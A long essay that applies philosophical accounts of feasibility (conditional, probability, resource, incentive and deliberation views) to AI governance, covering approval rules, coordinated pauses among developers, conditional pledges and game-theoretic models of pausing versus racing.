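The conditional account assumes that the agent tries, so an action can count as feasible even if the agent is incapable of trying. Philosophers had met this problem long before they wrote about feasibility. Some had analysed "can" as "would, if one tried", partly to explain how people could act otherwise even if earlier causes determine everything. Keith Lehrer objected in 1968 that such a conditional can be true of someone who still cannot act, because they may be unable to meet its condition.

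Southwood imagines that the Olympic swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological phobia of jellyfish, and that somebody is drowning at a beach where there are harmless jellyfish in the water. Phelps would easily save the person if he tried, but the phobia makes him incapable of trying. On the conditional account the rescue is feasible, so he cannot be excused on the ground that it was infeasible. Many people find that mistaken. The bad sport raises a similar problem for Brennan and Southwood. They call her handshake infeasible, which fits their definition if she would try and lose control, but not if her temper keeps her from trying at all.

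One reply is that a phobia may take effect only after the person tries. Lawford-Smith accepts that very strong pathologies make an action less feasible, because the agent would fail even after trying. If trying is a mental act, Phelps might resolve to dive in and find that his legs will not move. His chance of succeeding if he tried would then be low, and the account would give the intuitive answer. This reply works for people who can resolve to act, but Lehrer's objection still applies to anyone whose phobia prevents even that.

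Silva doubts that many such people exist. Citing research by the philosopher Hanna Pickard, Silva argues that addictions and phobias do not stop people from trying, since most heroin addicts find the motivation to quit without clinical help. Silva makes an exception for a "state of frenzy", such as the paralysing fear of someone facing an armed robber, but considers it too rare to matter to political philosophy. The evidence about addicts shows that most of them can try at some point, but not that each of them can at any moment, so it suggests that the counterexample is unusual without ruling it out. Rare emergencies may matter more to AI policy than to political philosophy, however, because officials could have only hours to respond to a serious accident.

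In an example from Estlund, Bill dumps his household garbage by the roadside because he is too selfish to bring himself to dispose of it properly. He has no phobia, compulsion or illness, and he wishes he had more willpower. Estlund thinks it would be silly for Bill to claim that his selfishness frees him from the duty to stop. If people have duties to do only what they can do, and Bill still has this duty, then he can stop, even though he cannot bring himself to. The same would apply to anyone else who made Bill's excuse, even if everyone were equally selfish. Estlund leaves open whether addictions, phobias and compulsions cancel a duty.

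Wiens rejects the step from "cannot bring himself to" to "can", and Estlund (2015) defends it in *Reply to Wiens*. The argument about Bill has a weakness similar to the one Silva found in Lawford-Smith. It infers that Bill has the ability from the moral judgement that he has a duty. That will persuade people who already accept the duty, as nearly everyone does with garbage, but not someone who doubts that governments have any duty to cap compute.

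Estlund also distinguishes having an excuse from having no duty. A person with a fear of heights might be unable to step onto a glass bridge to save somebody's life. The fear may reduce the blame, but the rescue may still have been required. The fear is a worse excuse if the same person could cross to save a cat. A government's incapacity would be similarly selective if it said it could not bring itself to restrict computing power but readily restricted the chips that a rival can buy.

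Stemplowska would replace the conditional account with one on which an action is feasible if those performing it know how to do it and respond appropriately to incentives. This separates mere unwillingness from inability. Estlund describes a doctor who cannot bring himself to work four extra hours a week for a dozen more patients, but would do it for slightly higher pay. On Stemplowska's account, he is merely unwilling, whereas Phelps would be unable to swim if no reward or threat could get him into the water. Stemplowska does not treat refusal on principle as an inability, because people who refuse to do something they think wrong are exercising their agency.

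The result of this test depends heavily on which incentives count, since a large enough bribe or threat would move almost anyone. But the test suits governments better than asking whether they are able to try, because its answers can be observed. If a government would cap compute to avoid losing an election, or because a rival offered to accept the same limit, then it is currently unwilling rather than unable to do so. This is probably true of most governments that reject a cap today, which makes them more like Bill than Phelps.

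## Views that count the obstacles to trying

If a government is unwilling to cap compute or unable to try, there will be no cap, so the difference does not matter to a forecaster. Under the conditional account, unwillingness does not affect whether a measure is feasible. Other accounts count some of the obstacles to trying against feasibility, such as fear, ideology, electoral incentives and lack of attention, but they differ on which ones.

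On the simple probability view, an action is feasible for an agent if the agent is sufficiently likely to do it, so every obstacle to trying counts. Southwood finds this view in academic work on basic income and on immigration, and a politician who says that a bill "isn't feasible in this parliament" probably means much the same. The chance of implementation, P(tried) × P(carried out | tried), must reach a minimum, and it does not matter which factor keeps it too low. This rules out a treaty that every government wants but none could enforce, as well as a law that a legislature could easily enforce but will never pass.

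### Prediction and excuses

This indifference to causes is an advantage for planning. Carey imagines activists who want to abolish capital punishment and have good reason to believe that appeals to human dignity will persuade few voters, while arguments about the cost of executions will persuade many. It would be irresponsible to campaign as if this made no difference. The voters could support abolition out of respect for human dignity, and the activists may blame them if they don't, but the activists cannot make them.

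People can also usefully predict their own motivation. Carey mentions dieters who tell friends their plans, or recruit a gym partner, because they expect their resolve to weaken. A government that expects to lose interest in AI safety could similarly give a regulator ten years of funding at the outset. The conditional account would not show the need for this, because it assumes that the government keeps trying.

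Predictions can also mislead. Carey warns that excessive pessimism steers people towards modest goals, and that reaching those goals may close off better ones later. Pessimism is especially hard to correct when a measure is unprecedented, because there are no past successes to cite against it. A published forecast that a bill has a 3% chance of passing may also discourage the donors and staff whose work would have improved its chances.

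The usual objection to the simple probability view is that it excuses people who are unwilling to act. Combined with the principle that "ought" implies "feasible", it implies that agents have no duty to do what they are unlikely to do. The lazy father would have no duty to attend the hockey game, and the lazier he became, the fewer duties he would have. *Replies to critics* (Estlund 2020) describes a harsher case, in which people are so incurably cruel that any workable institutions must accommodate their cruelty. A theory that limited justice to what people would willingly accept would then imply that justice required nothing better than those institutions.

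But the charge depends on both premises. As Southwood notes, many philosophers reject the principle that "ought" implies "feasible", and anyone who uses "feasible" only to forecast doesn't need that principle. The charge is much stronger against a legislator who justifies voting against a bill by forecasting that it will fail, because that legislator is citing a refusal to act as the reason for refusing.

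### What an assumed attempt hides

Estlund and others avoid the charge by assuming that the agent tries. Wiens (2012), in the working paper *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, argues that an account built on this assumption cannot take into account whatever prevents the agent from trying. Mistrust or hostility could double without changing the verdict on feasibility. Yet people often call things infeasible because of such obstacles. Wiens quotes the economist Marianne Hill, who said that closing tax loopholes was "more politically feasible" than raising taxes on American millionaires. Congress could presumably do either if it tried, so the two differ mostly in how willing it is to try.

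Wiens also objects to Lawford-Smith's moral reason for assuming an attempt, on the grounds that philosophers should work out what feasibility is before they ask whether it limits anyone's duties.

People may also have respectable reasons for not trying. Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, points out that well-meaning agents may hold back when the stakes are high and they cannot be sure that others will cooperate. He suggests that this is why international economic cooperation broke down between the world wars. Similarly, a legislature might favour strict rules for AI developers but fear that the developers would move to a country without them. It would be unfair to call this laziness, and a feasibility assessment that ignored the fear would be unhelpful.

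Wiens's appeal to ordinary speech is less convincing. Southwood observes that competent speakers use "feasible" both with and without regard to motivation, so usage cannot settle the dispute. One of Wiens's own examples can also be read both ways. Prodipto Ghosh, a former Indian civil servant, said it was not feasible for India to go beyond voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases, because growth would suffer. Wiens takes this as evidence that reluctance limits feasibility. But elsewhere in the working paper he attributes the remark to India's commitment to growth, because people with a commitment tend to overlook resources they could use only by giving it up. He advises setting such commitments aside when assessing feasibility. If we follow that advice, we should conclude that India could cut more but prefers not to, which is what a supporter of the conditional account would say.

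A narrower point survives. Anyone who plans with the conditional account also needs some idea of what keeps the chance of an attempt low.

### The resource frontier

Wiens's alternative starts from the production possibility frontier in economics, which marks the largest combinations of goods that an economy can produce with a given supply of workers, machines and materials. Combinations on or inside the frontier are feasible.

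The working paper has a simpler version, in which a shopper has $100 to spend on three goods that cost $5, $10 and $15. It is feasible to buy three of the first, four of the second and three of the third, which cost exactly $100, but not five of each, which would cost $150.

Wiens extends the idea from money to everything people need to change a society, including technology, institutions and motivation. He calls these all-purpose resources. People can convert some resources into others, as when a government uses schools and laws to encourage public spirit. They can also invest resources now to have more later. A stock of resources is attainable if people could reach it in these ways, and a state of affairs is feasible only if some attainable stock would be enough to bring it about.

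The resources have to be available together. Wiens imagines a reform that needs 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million, though he admits that nobody can measure motivation in units. A society might be able to meet each requirement separately but not all at once. For example, a legislature might have enough technical staff to run an approval office for AI models, but lose them if it wins the votes to create the office by promising to shrink the civil service.

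Wiens also gives a formal model. It describes a possible world w at a time t by four features:

w_t = ⟨r, v, c, s⟩

Here r is the stock of resources, v is the set of processes for converting one resource into another, c is the set of causal processes by which resources produce social outcomes, and s is the social and political state of affairs. An outcome is feasible only if it occurs in at least one world consistent with these four features of today's world. Checking this means asking first whether people could get from the present stock of resources to the stock the outcome requires, and then whether they could use that stock to produce the outcome.

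Wiens counts some obstacles to trying, because fears, prejudices, social norms and incentives all affect how motivated people are. But in a footnote, he says that motivational limits exclude only the options that people find themselves incapable of choosing, which leaves open many that they will not in fact choose. A measure can therefore pass his test even if the legislature is unwilling to adopt it, especially if campaigners have the means to change legislators' minds. It fails only if no available persuasion, money or institutional reform could produce the votes. His account is closer to the conditional account than his criticism of it suggests.

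The two accounts differ more over effort. In the working paper, Wiens says that the conditional account measures the risk of failure, while his own measures how much success would strain the agent's resources. Lawford-Smith considers it feasible for Brett to perform his wife's favourite opera, even though it would be very difficult for him. Wiens calls it relatively infeasible, because getting what he needs in time would strain his resources too much. They also disagree about roulette. The conditional account ranks doubling the money as more feasible than tripling it, because a bet on black doubles the stake with a probability of 0.474, while a bet on a dozen numbers triples it with a probability of 0.316. Wiens doubts that this is a question of feasibility, because the gambler cannot influence the wheel.

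People choosing between AI safety measures need to know how likely each one is to fail and what resources it requires. An approval system might be almost certain to work but occupy hundreds of scarce evaluators, while voluntary pledges would require few resources but be likely to fail. Wiens advises against combining the two factors into a single score, because decision-makers will want to trade one against the other.

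Southwood's test is harder to use for deciding whether a measure is feasible. In the working paper he treated it as both necessary and sufficient for feasibility, but in the later paper he claims only that it is necessary, which leaves open what else feasibility requires. He notes, for example, that winning the lottery is compatible with almost anyone's present resources, so the test does not exclude flukes.

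It is also unclear how many conversions to allow. The philosopher Guillery points out that allowing only one would rule out a policy that needs a change in public opinion and then a larger budget, even if both were easy to get. Allowing any number would make almost everything count as feasible, including proportional representation for the British Parliament. Wiens doubts that anyone can locate the frontier with confidence, particularly beyond the medium term. The account seems more useful for listing what a measure would consume than for deciding whether the measure is feasible.

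### Incentives that nobody is offering

Stemplowska's account separates the unwilling from the unable by how they would respond to incentives. *The incentives account of feasibility* (2020) holds, in simplified form, that an action is feasible if some incentive would make the agent likely to perform it successfully. This is stricter than Estlund's account, because it excludes actions that an agent could complete but that no incentive would induce the agent to attempt. Stemplowska used an earlier version, in a working paper, to support the claim that some collective actions are less feasible than they look.

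Southwood tests the incentives account with two examples. Southwood will almost certainly never read the complete works of the French novelist Alain Robbe-Grillet, having heard from a friend that they are insufferably dull, but would read them if somebody threatened to burn down the house, so reading them is feasible on this account. The second example resembles the swimmer with the jellyfish phobia. Alarice is a concert pianist with a pathological aversion to "Chopsticks", and presumably no threat or reward would get her to try to play it, so playing it is infeasible for her on the same account.

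According to Carey, the incentive has to be conceptually possible, but nobody needs to be able to offer it. The second part seems necessary if feasibility limits duties. If only incentives actually on offer counted, the lazy father would acquire a duty to attend the hockey game when a neighbour offered him $20, and lose it when the neighbour withdrew the offer. A legislature could also then escape its duties by refusing to meet anyone who might give it a reason to act.

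However, the clause makes the verdict almost useless to anyone planning a campaign. A legislature might agree to restrict AI developers if every developer begged for restrictions, or if an AI system killed a thousand people. Campaigners have no way to make every developer do that, and they must not cause the deaths. As Carey points out, an action can count as feasible on this account even if there is no chance that anyone will attempt it. Campaigners need a list of only the incentives that somebody can supply, with an estimate of how likely each is to work.

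An incentive can also change how well the attempt goes. In the weeks after a disaster, developers might cooperate with a regulator they would have fought a month earlier, but frightened legislators might write a bad law. On this account, a measure is feasible if there is at least one incentive under which the agent would probably succeed. The attempt could still go badly under a more likely incentive.

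It is also hard to say which refusals should count. Stemplowska makes an exception for refusals on principle, such as refusing to lie even to save a life, by asking what the person would do if they did not think the action wrong. Guillery objects that people can be just as stubborn without moral reasons. Someone might be so determined to finish a project that no incentive would make them stop, although they could stop at any time if they wanted to.

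Southwood raises a more basic problem by asking why an agent's moral beliefs can't make an action infeasible if the agent's emotional reactions can. Southwood suspects that nobody can decide which of the two can make an action infeasible without first deciding which actions are worth deliberating about. The problem could easily arise in a legislature, where members who oppose AI regulation as an attack on free enterprise may be acting on a moral belief, on party loyalty or on both. If no incentive would move them, our judgment of whether regulation is feasible depends on whether we call their motive a moral belief or party loyalty.

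### Options worth deliberating about

Southwood therefore starts with deliberation. People generally think it inappropriate to deliberate about whether, when or how to do something infeasible. So on this view, the role of feasibility claims is to settle which options an agent has, not to help the agent choose between them. For example, a surfer recovering from an accident might count enjoyment as a reason to surf again and danger as a reason not to. The fact that surfing is feasible isn't a reason either way, and only means that the surfer has a decision to make.

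Southwood compares feasibility to legal jurisdiction. Australia can pass a law requiring a licence to drive a moped in Australia, but an Australian rule requiring skateboarders in New Zealand to wear helmets would have no legal force, however sensible. Agents similarly have a "domain of deliberative jurisdiction", and infeasible actions lie outside it.

What counts as feasible depends on the purpose of deliberation, which Southwood takes to be determining what we will do by deciding what to do. On this account, an action is infeasible if something prevents us from performing it or if we are incapable of deciding to perform it. Alarice's playing "Chopsticks" is infeasible because she cannot decide to play it. A success is also infeasible if it would owe too little to the decision, such as hitting a bullseye 100 times in a row while blindfolded. Reading Robbe-Grillet is feasible because a decision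 to read the books would settle the matter, although deliberating about it may be a waste of time.

The facts determine what is feasible, even if the agent is mistaken about them. Southwood imagines rescuers working out how to save ten trapped miners who, unknown to them, are already dead. The rescuers are acting rationally, but saving the miners is not feasible. An AI regulator might similarly spend months planning inspections around a tool that turns out not to work.

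Southwood also discusses a case very close to that of an unwilling legislature. He argues that the US Republican Party could certainly deliberate about adopting radical gun control, even though adopting it would contradict the party's core values and lose it elections. People who call the policy infeasible for these reasons tacitly have a narrower action in mind, which is adopting gun control while keeping the party's values and voters, and that may well be infeasible.

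This is a good way to interpret legislators who call an AI bill infeasible. They may mean that they cannot pass it without losing donations, a coalition partner or their seats. Once they say which of these they fear losing, others can ask whether keeping it is worth giving up the bill.

Southwood's account is less useful to people outside the legislature. Practical deliberation, as Southwood defines it, is about one's own conduct, and campaigners can decide only whether to campaign, not how legislators will vote. Their campaign may be worth deliberating about even if it will probably fail. Southwood lets the required probability of success vary with the stakes but doesn't give a figure.

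Southwood accepts that the account is "empty" in one sense, because it defines feasibility by its role. Some philosophers of mind similarly define a belief by what it does rather than by the brain state behind it. Possibility, probability or a disposition to respond to incentives might each fill the role of feasibility. Southwood guesses that some disposition will fill it best.

### One word with several functions

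Carey agrees that feasibility judgements help people choose what to deliberate about, but says people also use them to assign blame, predict what will happen and compare a proposal with things that have worked before. Different accounts suit different uses. Estlund's and Stemplowska's are designed for assigning blame, while the simple probability view is better for prediction.

Carey takes the comparative function from Wiens, who wants political philosophers to spend less time on ideals and more on diagnosing actual failures. Calling a proposal feasible in this sense means saying that it resembles something that has succeeded elsewhere. Supporters of approval requirements for AI models could point to aviation, where regulators certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers. This precedent gives some reason to expect success, but only a weak one if evaluators understand AI models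 much less well than engineers understand aircraft.

Southwood considered this kind of pluralism and rejected it, partly because we often blame people for not doing what was infeasible for them at the time, since their own earlier actions or bad character may have made it infeasible. Carey answers that we blame such people because they could have acted differently at some earlier point. That seems right for a legislature that dismissed its technical experts and now cannot run an approval system, since it is to blame for the dismissals. But a critic then has to examine the legislature's record as well as its present abilities.

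Carey recommends first deciding what a judgement of feasibility is for, then choosing the account that best serves that purpose. The best account for prediction is the one that most accurately predicts success and failure, which people can check against events. The best account for blame is the one that fits our moral intuitions, which is much harder to check when people disagree about whether a measure is desirable.

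Guillery also thinks that "feasible" has several senses, but distinguishes them by which facts the speaker holds fixed. In Guillery's example, a party with a few seats in parliament wants to introduce participatory democracy. If it is deciding whether to form a coalition to pass the reform, it should probably hold current public opinion and the current parties fixed, so the reform looks infeasible. If it is deciding whether to spend years changing public opinion, it makes no sense to hold that opinion fixed, and the same reform may be feasible.

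An outcome is feasible if, given the facts the speaker has chosen, the agent could bring it about intentionally, competently and safely. "Competently" means that success owes enough to the agent's skill. "Safely" means that the agent would also have succeeded if circumstances had been slightly different. Suppose a skilled darts player stands behind a wall and could see the board only if a landslide happened to move a heavy rock into place for her to stand on. If she then hit the bullseye, her success would show skill, but it would not be safe, because she could easily have been left without the rock. Hitting the bullseye is therefore infeasible for her.

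This flexibility can be abused, because opponents can make almost any bill seem infeasible by holding the current votes fixed. Guillery offers no general rule for choosing which facts to hold fixed. Carey's advice helps, since the purpose of a judgement often indicates which ones to choose. A forecaster should hold fixed how legislators are likely to vote, but a critic deciding whether to blame them for their votes should not.

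Some people would rather drop the word "feasible" and say exactly what they mean. Southwood resists this because all uses of the word share a role in deliberation, and Carey resists it because it would be hard to change how people talk. Neither reason is much of an obstacle for someone writing a policy memo, who can give the chance that anyone tries the measure and the chance that it succeeds if they do.

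### One unwilling legislature

In a hypothetical country with several leading AI companies, a bill would forbid the companies to release their most capable models without a regulator's approval. The regulator already has the evaluators, money and legal powers it would need. Most legislators oppose the bill because they expect it to slow growth and cost them donations, but would support it if enough voters demanded it. If there is a 10% chance that they pass and fund the bill within two years, and an 80% chance that the approval system works if they do, the chance of successful implementation is 8%.

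The accounts agree on all these facts but differ over whether the legislators' reluctance should affect whether the measure is judged feasible. A voter, a forecaster, a campaigner and a critic have different reasons to care about the answer.

| Account | Question about the approval rule | Verdict | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical possibility | Do the laws of nature allow it, and can people build the tools? | Feasible | A voter checking whether a candidate's promise is possible at all |
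| Conditional success | Would it probably work if the legislature tried? | Feasible, at 80% | A voter deciding whether to demand it, or a critic assigning blame |
| Simple probability | Will it probably happen? | Infeasible, at 8% | A forecaster |
| All-purpose resources | Could people assemble the staff, money, institutions and votes together? | Passes this necessary test if campaigners can win enough votes with the means they have | A campaigner drawing up a budget |
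| Incentives | Would any conceivable incentive lead the legislature to try and probably succeed? | Feasible, since pressure from voters would do it | A critic separating unwillingness from inability |
| Deliberation | Could the legislature settle the matter by deciding? | Feasible, though perhaps not while keeping every donor | A voter whose representative says there is nothing to decide |
| Several functions | What is the judgement for? | Feasible for blame and deliberation, infeasible for prediction | A campaigner who has to criticise legislators and also predict their votes |
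| Facts held fixed | Which facts does the speaker treat as unchangeable? | Infeasible with present votes fixed, feasible if votes can change | A campaigner choosing between lobbying now and changing public opinion first |

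## Who has to try: one company, one state or all together

A legislature can adopt an approval rule by voting for it, but no single company or government can slow AI development everywhere. The chance that a worldwide slowdown succeeds if tried therefore depends on who tries.

Suppose success means that the world's most capable models improve at half their present speed for a year. The chance of success might be 2% if one leading developer slows its own work, because its rivals will carry on, and 90% if every leading developer slows down. These figures are invented, but realistic ones would probably be just as far apart. A developer acting alone would still almost certainly succeed at the smaller task of slowing its own work.

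Anthropic has already delayed training on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. It mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose almost half its lead, while its rivals would not have to slow down. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report that compared lone and joint pauses, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark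 write that a lone pause would change who is in front without creating the wider deliberation they think is missing.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sorts his proposals by who has to act. Anthropic can give outside evaluators employee-level access without anyone else's agreement. Companies in democratic countries would have to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and some of that is legally difficult without government support. Slowing development worldwide would also require democratic governments to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

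A state can make the agreement between companies much easier. If Congress set a speed limit on AI development, one decision would replace several, and American developers would have to trust only the regulator instead of each other. The limit would not bind developers in China, though, so the United States could be very likely to succeed at slowing its own companies but much less likely to slow the world.

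### When "we" changes its meaning

Brennan and Southwood warn against using "we" to mean one group when saying who could act and another when saying who ought to. For example, someone might argue that we could stop the AI race if we tried, so we ought to stop it. The group that could stop it includes every leading developer and several governments. If "we" ought to stop it refers to the British government, or to a newspaper's readers, the conclusion does not follow, because neither could do it.

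The same shift can produce a false excuse. A company may say, "We cannot stop the race because others would continue, so we have no duty to slow down." The company cannot stop the race, but it can slow its own work. Whether it should is a separate question that depends on what slowing down would achieve.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, avoids this problem. The signatories say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They ask one agent, the US government, to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The government could support that effort even if no other country agreed to slow down.

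### Easy actions that a crowd cannot perform

Naming the whole group does not solve everything, because the conditional account gives odd results for groups. Stemplowska asks whether everyone on Earth who is physically able could touch their own nose next Tuesday. They would probably succeed if they all tried, so on this account it is highly feasible, even more so than a football team carrying out a plan to score, which takes skill and luck. Yet football teams regularly carry out such plans, and nobody knows how to get billions of people to touch their noses on the same day. The account also implies that anyone who wanted world peace should prefer a policy of universal kindness to reforming the UN's peacekeeping force.

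Stemplowska argues that the conditional account applies even to billions of strangers. A defender of the account might object that they are not an agent, but she answers that we can list them as agent 1, agent 2 and so on, and ask what would happen if each of them tried. She thinks the mass action itself is infeasible, not just that no one person could organise it, because most of the people involved would not know that anyone wanted them to take part.

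Her own account, which she calls the constrained account, adds a requirement about knowledge to the incentives test. A collective action is feasible if there is some conceivable set of incentives, one for each member, under which:

- the members would be likely to try to do their parts;
- they would be likely to succeed in doing them; and
- each would know how to carry out the action, or at least that their part is needed, without having to learn it from the offer of the incentive.

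Stemplowska illustrates the knowledge requirement with two people in separate rooms, each with a row of 1,000 numbered buttons. They can save a life by pressing the same number, but they cannot communicate. If they choose at random, their chance of success is one in 1,000. Both are willing and able to press any button, so they lack only knowledge of what the other will do, and a phone call would make the rescue easy.

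It also has to be likely that all the members will act, not just that any given one will. If five developers are each 80% likely to do their part, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five do is 0.8^5, or about 33%. That is below the 50% that Stemplowska assumes, for simplicity, as the minimum for feasibility.

She applies the account to a puzzle of Estlund's about two doctors, Slice and Patch. A patient will die unless Slice operates and Patch stitches the wound. An operation without stitches would make the death agonising. Both doctors go golfing, and each would have gone whatever the other did. It seems that somebody has done wrong, but Slice should not cut if Patch will be absent, and Patch has nothing to stitch if Slice does not cut. Estlund notes that conditional duties do not solve the puzzle, because if each doctor's duty to act applies only when the other acts,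 neither has broken it.

Stemplowska concludes that saving the patient was not feasible for the doctors, and that neither acted wrongly by failing to do it. This is less lenient than it sounds, because she assumes that the doctors cannot communicate and that each has good reason to expect the other to be absent. If Slice could bring Patch to the operating table, it would be wrong for Slice to go golfing.

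The heads of AI companies are in that second position, since they can talk to each other, but they have no agreed plan. Anthropic says a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Until developers settle those terms, none of them can know when it is supposed to act. On Stemplowska's account, a joint pause next Tuesday is therefore infeasible, but a joint pause next year may be feasible. Developers could start negotiating the terms now, as far as the law allows, so they cannot use the lack of a plan as an excuse for long.

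### Three games

Developers who know exactly what a pause requires may still prefer to race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has three simple models of this situation. In each, two developers decide separately whether to pause or race. The numbers below are invented and show how good each result is for the developer making the choice.

| Game | Both pause | Race while the other pauses | Both race | Pause while the other races |
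|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Deadlock | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, but can each catch a hare alone. A developer is in this game if it thinks a race could end in disaster even for the winner. It wants to pause if the other side does, but it most fears pausing alone. Let p be the probability that the other side pauses. The expected results are:

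Pause: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

Race: 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

Pausing is better for a developer when 4p > p + 2, where p is the probability that the other developer pauses, so p must be above 2/3. Two developers who both want a joint pause will therefore race if each thinks the other is only 60% likely to pause, even if neither is greedy or reckless.

A joint pause is harder to achieve with more rivals. Suppose a developer has four rivals, and one that keeps racing does as much damage as all four would. The probability that all four pause must then be above 2/3. If they decide independently, each must be at least 90% likely to pause.

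In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer also prefers a joint pause to a joint race, but it most prefers to race while the other side pauses. Racing is better whatever the other side does, since it brings 4 instead of 3 if the other pauses and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. In deadlock, the developer prefers a joint race to a joint pause, perhaps because it thinks the danger is small or the benefits of AI are too good to delay.

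Verification helps in the stag hunt because evidence that the other side has stopped raises p. Verification also makes pausing alone less damaging, because a developer that quickly discovers its rival is still racing can start again. If that raises the payoff from pausing alone from 0 to 1, the threshold for p falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

In the prisoner's dilemma, trust alone is not enough, because a developer that is sure the other side will pause has even more to gain by cheating. Verification has to make cheating worse on average than pausing. Suppose inspectors detect cheating with probability d, and the other side then resumes before the cheater has gained anything. Cheating brings 2 if detected and 4 if not, or 4 − 2d on average. Keeping to the pause brings 3, so it is better when d is above 1/2. If detection came too late to prevent some of the gain, d would have to be higher.

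In deadlock, even perfect inspection won't produce a pause on its own. It rules out secret racing, but the developer values a joint race at 3 and a joint pause at 2, so it will still choose the race. Someone would have to change what the developer wants, or offer it something worth more than the difference. One important player in deadlock can also block a pause that all the others want. Spending on inspection technology is therefore worthwhile only if the main players are in one of the other two games. Whether governments can be brought to want a pause is a separate dispute.

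It is hard to tell from public statements which game a developer is in, because the pressure not to slow down unilaterally, which the employees describe, exists in all three. The game can also depend on the measure, so the same person can be in deadlock over a full pause and in a stag hunt over a slower pace. In November 2026, Amodei rejected a halt partly because of the benefits of AI, which sounds like deadlock. But he also wants the industry to slow down. He had explained in September that this means taking enough time to make models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it, rather than halting training. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

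### What the companies have promised

Of the statements that Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2026, Anthropic's from June comes closest to a promise to pause if others do. Anthropic says that if verification systems existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as its leading rivals verifiably did the same. This is a forecast of what Anthropic would do, and it depends on both conditions. An article in the legal publication Lawfare is therefore a little generous in describing the statement as a leading company saying that it is prepared to halt its most profitable work if its competitors do the same.

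OpenAI's commitment to slow or stop work, by contrast, depends on how dangerous its own system is, not on what other companies do. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes that OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard, and that it has done so before. Lehane also calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, want an international organisation that would let the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", but they do not say that OpenAI would pause if its rivals did.

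OpenAI's promise could take effect without any agreement, but OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. Under Anthropic's promise, the company would respond to what others do, but the promise has no force until somebody builds the verification systems. Anthropic has also made a promise like OpenAI's, since Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

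### Is a conditional pledge an attempt?

If every developer promised to pause once the others had paused, they could all keep racing without breaking their promises. Like Slice and Patch, each would have a conditional duty that nothing triggers. A conditional pledge is therefore not an attempt to pause, and a forecaster who counted it as one would overestimate P(tried).

A pledge may still make a later attempt more likely. In a stag hunt, a credible statement that a company would join a pause gives its rivals reason to raise their estimate of p. But the pledge alone is weak evidence, because a company in deadlock could make the same one if it was confident that the conditions would never be met. Preparation that takes money and effort is better evidence. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and it says it will help build the systems that a credible pause would need. Forecasters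 can separately estimate the chance that this work will make a pause possible.

Several conditional pledges would become a joint one if each depended on the other developers signing instead of pausing. Each developer could promise to stop training above an agreed size on a fixed date, provided that every other developer on a list had signed the same promise by then. No developer would have to stop before the others, and all of them would be bound once the last one signed. The agreement would also need the terms that Anthropic lists and inspectors able to check compliance.

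Every developer on the list gets a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and some of them still have not. A shorter list would be easier to complete, but a developer left off it could overtake those who had stopped. The list would therefore probably have to include Chinese AI companies.

Leading companies have signed a joint safety accord, but it sets no precedent for a joint slowdown. In September 2026, six of them joined President Trump in a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

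Some critics think companies should not be the ones to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. This concern is a good reason to prefer a law to a private agreement. A law would also bind companies that refused to sign, and it could remove the legal obstacles to coordination that Amodei mentions. But the legislature's willingness to try would then matter most.

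## Is a lack of political will a limit or a choice? The dispute over pausing AI

A government that refuses to pause AI development is making a choice, but campaigners, companies and other governments have to plan around its refusal. The dispute over a pause is largely about how hard such refusals are to change. It is also about whether people who call a pause infeasible help cause the refusals they predict.

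A pause would stop the training of more capable models for a time, whereas pacing would slow it. Both can cause the same delay. Suppose developers working at full speed would reach some dangerous level of ability in 12 months. They would take 24 months if they either stopped for a year or worked at half speed throughout. Pacing would give safety researchers newer models to study along the way, but inspectors would have to measure how fast models were improving. During a pause, they would mainly have to check that nobody was carrying out a large training run.

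### Why Amodei wants to slow down but not stop

In November 2026, Amodei gave three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. The last two are reasons to think a pause undesirable, but they have no bearing on whether governments would attempt one or succeed. The first counts against a pause by democracies alone, but it counts against a joint pause with China only if China would refuse to join or would cheat. Amodei seems to think some cooperation with China is possible, since he wants the United States to pursue coordination on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

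When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because developers could not have used the extra time well. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a serious degree. Slowing down to study their dangers seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

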